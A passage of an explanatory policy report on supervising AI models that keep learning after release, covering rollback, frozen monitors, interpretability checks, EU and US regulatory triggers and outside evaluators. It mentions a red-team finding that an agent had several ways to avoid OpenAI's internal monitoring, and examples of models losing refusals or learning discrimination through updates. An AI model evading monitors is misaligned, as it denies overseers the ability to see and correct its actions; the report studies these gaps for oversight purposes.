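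Rollback, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, repairs the model once someone notices a problem, but it doesn't undo what the bad version already did, such as sending emails or writing insecure code into a customer's product. Rollback can also fail if the agent keeps written notes, because the restored model may pick up the same bad behavior from notes the faulty version wrote. An operator therefore has to check or restore the notes as well. An easier precaution is to apply each update only after a monitor has approved the output it would teach the model to repeat, though the model will still learn from any bad output the monitor misses.

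### Fixed parts and internal checks

The Initiative's proposal to keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the model has a partial precedent in TTT-E2E, which updates only some of its MLPs. This split protects the stable part, but the model's answer depends on both parts. In the fragile tiny model, the weights behind *h₂* never changed, but the refusal disappeared because a change to a single later weight let *h₂* affect the answer. A separate frozen monitor is a cleaner division because the learning model can't change it, but it can check only the answers and actions it receives.

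Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, might catch problems that tests of behaviour can't. The Initiative compares today's evaluations to a driving test for a car that then rebuilds its own engine, and internal checks to confirming that the brakes are still attached. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, a program could check all 50 after every update, using far less computation than trying thousands of prompts. These checks might also reveal that a mechanism was weakening before the model's behaviour changed.

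In the tiny model, anyone who looked at the weights would see that the fragile version computes a large value and never uses it. Real models have far too many weights to read this way. Current methods also map a model whose weights are fixed, and researchers lack mature ways to tell whether a feature has survived a million updates, moved elsewhere in the network or stopped mattering. The Initiative calls this a research gap. A developer who keeps discarding updates that fail an internal check and retrying until one passes may also end up keeping updates that do damage the check doesn't detect.

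### Keeping a certified version to return to

In-Cell Learning, by Liu and colleagues, stores new knowledge in the rounding gaps of a compressed model. It has the most developed answer to the loss of certification, which is to treat each ordinary update as a minor version of the released file and only a re-rounding of the weights as a major version.

This is attractive to an auditor because the check is exact, and few other properties of a language model can be tested so precisely. A program compares every constrained weight with the released file, and in one long run it found a single weight out of 1.4 billion that had left its cell.

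It tests only a narrow property, though. Over a full cycle of six tasks, the updated model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points. It lost 8.2 of those points after the first task, before the researchers had re-rounded any weights and while the file still matched the released one exactly. Its scores on three other general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points over the cycle. An unchanged file therefore doesn't guarantee unchanged quality. An auditor gains an exact record of each increment, but someone still has to test the model in use.

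### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act already has a rule for systems that keep learning, which applies if they are high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or sets credit scores. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains that it then needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose.

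Article 43(4) makes an exception for learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, it covers changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that these changes don't count as substantial modifications if the technical documentation describes them. The provider must also have assessed them in advance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page. The law therefore approves a plan for learning, much as the testing proposals would approve an update procedure.

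It can be hard to tell which changes a plan covers. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, describes a hypothetical retailer whose software screens job applications. If the retailer also starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis, this is probably a substantial modification. If it only retrains the software on the last twelve months of applications, the answer is less clear, because even routine retraining can change how well the software works for different groups of people. Providers can choose how broad a plan to write. A broad plan would avoid repeated assessments, but it would be harder to show in advance that everything it allows is safe.

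CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system rates how risky an operation is, and other systems use its rating. The supplier of the first system retrains it within an approved plan, and its ratings become more accurate. But one of the other systems, which watches for patients getting worse after surgery, uses the rating to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. Its makers tested it with the old ratings, so it may now miss patients who need help, even though nobody has changed it and each supplier has followed the rules.

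These rules don't bind anyone yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. It also isn't clear how the AI Act's assessment fits with the existing rules for medical devices when a device keeps learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*.

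Most chatbots and coding assistants aren't high-risk systems, but the Act regulates the general-purpose models behind them. Those rules have applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare a changed system with. Without that assessment, the exception for planned learning can't apply.

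A company that builds a high-risk agent on such a model does need an assessment. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that an agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. As of April 2026, when they wrote, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on behaviour that changes during use.

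### What American rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving planned changes in advance. A 2022 law lets it approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, and the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan must describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then update the device without a new application, as long as it stays within the plan.

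For example, a company that makes software for finding tumours in scans might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals, and to release a version only if it still finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed test set. This works because the software has one job and doctors can agree on what counts as a correct answer. A general assistant does thousands of jobs, and nobody has thought to test for many of the failures that worry safety researchers. A similar plan might work for checking whether a coding assistant's code passes tests, but it would be a poor measure of the assistant's honesty.

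Banking has no such template. US regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026). That paper studies agents that handle credit applications. In its design, the model stays fixed and only the surrounding software can change. Each change goes through a measured test before it is adopted, so a bank can show an examiner exactly what it altered.

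Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

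Liability would be complicated for a model that learns from its customers. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that makes sure its model doesn't discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and may have had no way to notice. The developer understands the risk best but didn't control what happened. Today the people who know most about a model usually also shape it, but with continual learning those could be different people.

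### Would the legal triggers notice gradual improvement?

A rule that applies at release has to define which updates count as a new release. If a model updated every five hours and each update counted, a regulator would have to approve about 1,750 versions of it a year. A company could get approval for a modest model and let it learn for years if no update counted. A model that a company uses only for its own research might never be released, and a software intelligence explosion would begin with such a model.

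Rules based on training compute can also miss models that improve through many small updates. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that started at half that amount and ran back-to-back five-hour updates, each adding 10²¹ operations, would take about 28 years to reach the threshold, however much it had learned by then. The threshold is also a weak guide to ability, since according to Kaplan most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

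The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have a related test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, updates of 10²¹ operations each would add up to a third in about 14 months, but each update would be only a two-thousandth of the threshold. The rule would therefore apply to such a company only if regulators added the updates together.

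Gradual change would be easier to detect if the triggers for review didn't depend on when a new model begins. One such trigger is a fixed schedule, which SB 53 already uses in part. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Another trigger is a measured change in ability since the last full examination, which would work even if the company never announced a new version. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would need a measurement like this, though it would miss dangerous abilities that the chosen tests don't cover.

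Wilf-Townsend doubts that regulating companies instead of models would fully solve the problem, because how carefully a company develops a model may matter less if its customers do much of the later training. He expects pressure for continuous monitoring, possibly of each customer's version, and warns that this could seriously invade people's privacy. Regulators might instead control how developers allow their models to change.

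### Supervising the training as it happens

Companies have begun some of this supervision themselves, mainly for ordinary training and internal use. A service like Cursor's is in effect a reinforcement learning run that never ends, so the closest existing practice to supervising one is probably the monitoring of reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

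Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when the researchers started, and that an agent had several ways to avoid the existing monitoring. Although OpenAI had the expertise and a strong reason to watch its own models, it took outsiders to document these gaps.

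Outside evaluators are also getting more lasting access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access much like its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements of set scope with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

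People who work inside a company can follow a changing model more closely than a visiting tester can. They could see the update logs, notice when a reward starts to reinforce the wrong behavior and ask for a pause. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators have only the access the company grants. Six people also can't inspect an update every five hours, so they would mainly test whether the company's automated checks work.

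A January 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), obtained by Axios, finds that policymakers have no reliable view of how far the automation of AI research has gone and depend too heavily on what companies choose to disclose. CSET's researchers recommend more transparency, targeted reporting and updated safety frameworks, but caution that badly designed requirements could backfire.

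METR's October estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing is an early example of what such reporting could provide. It measures the pace of research directly, so it doesn't depend on a release or a computing threshold. But no law required Anthropic to show METR the evidence behind it.
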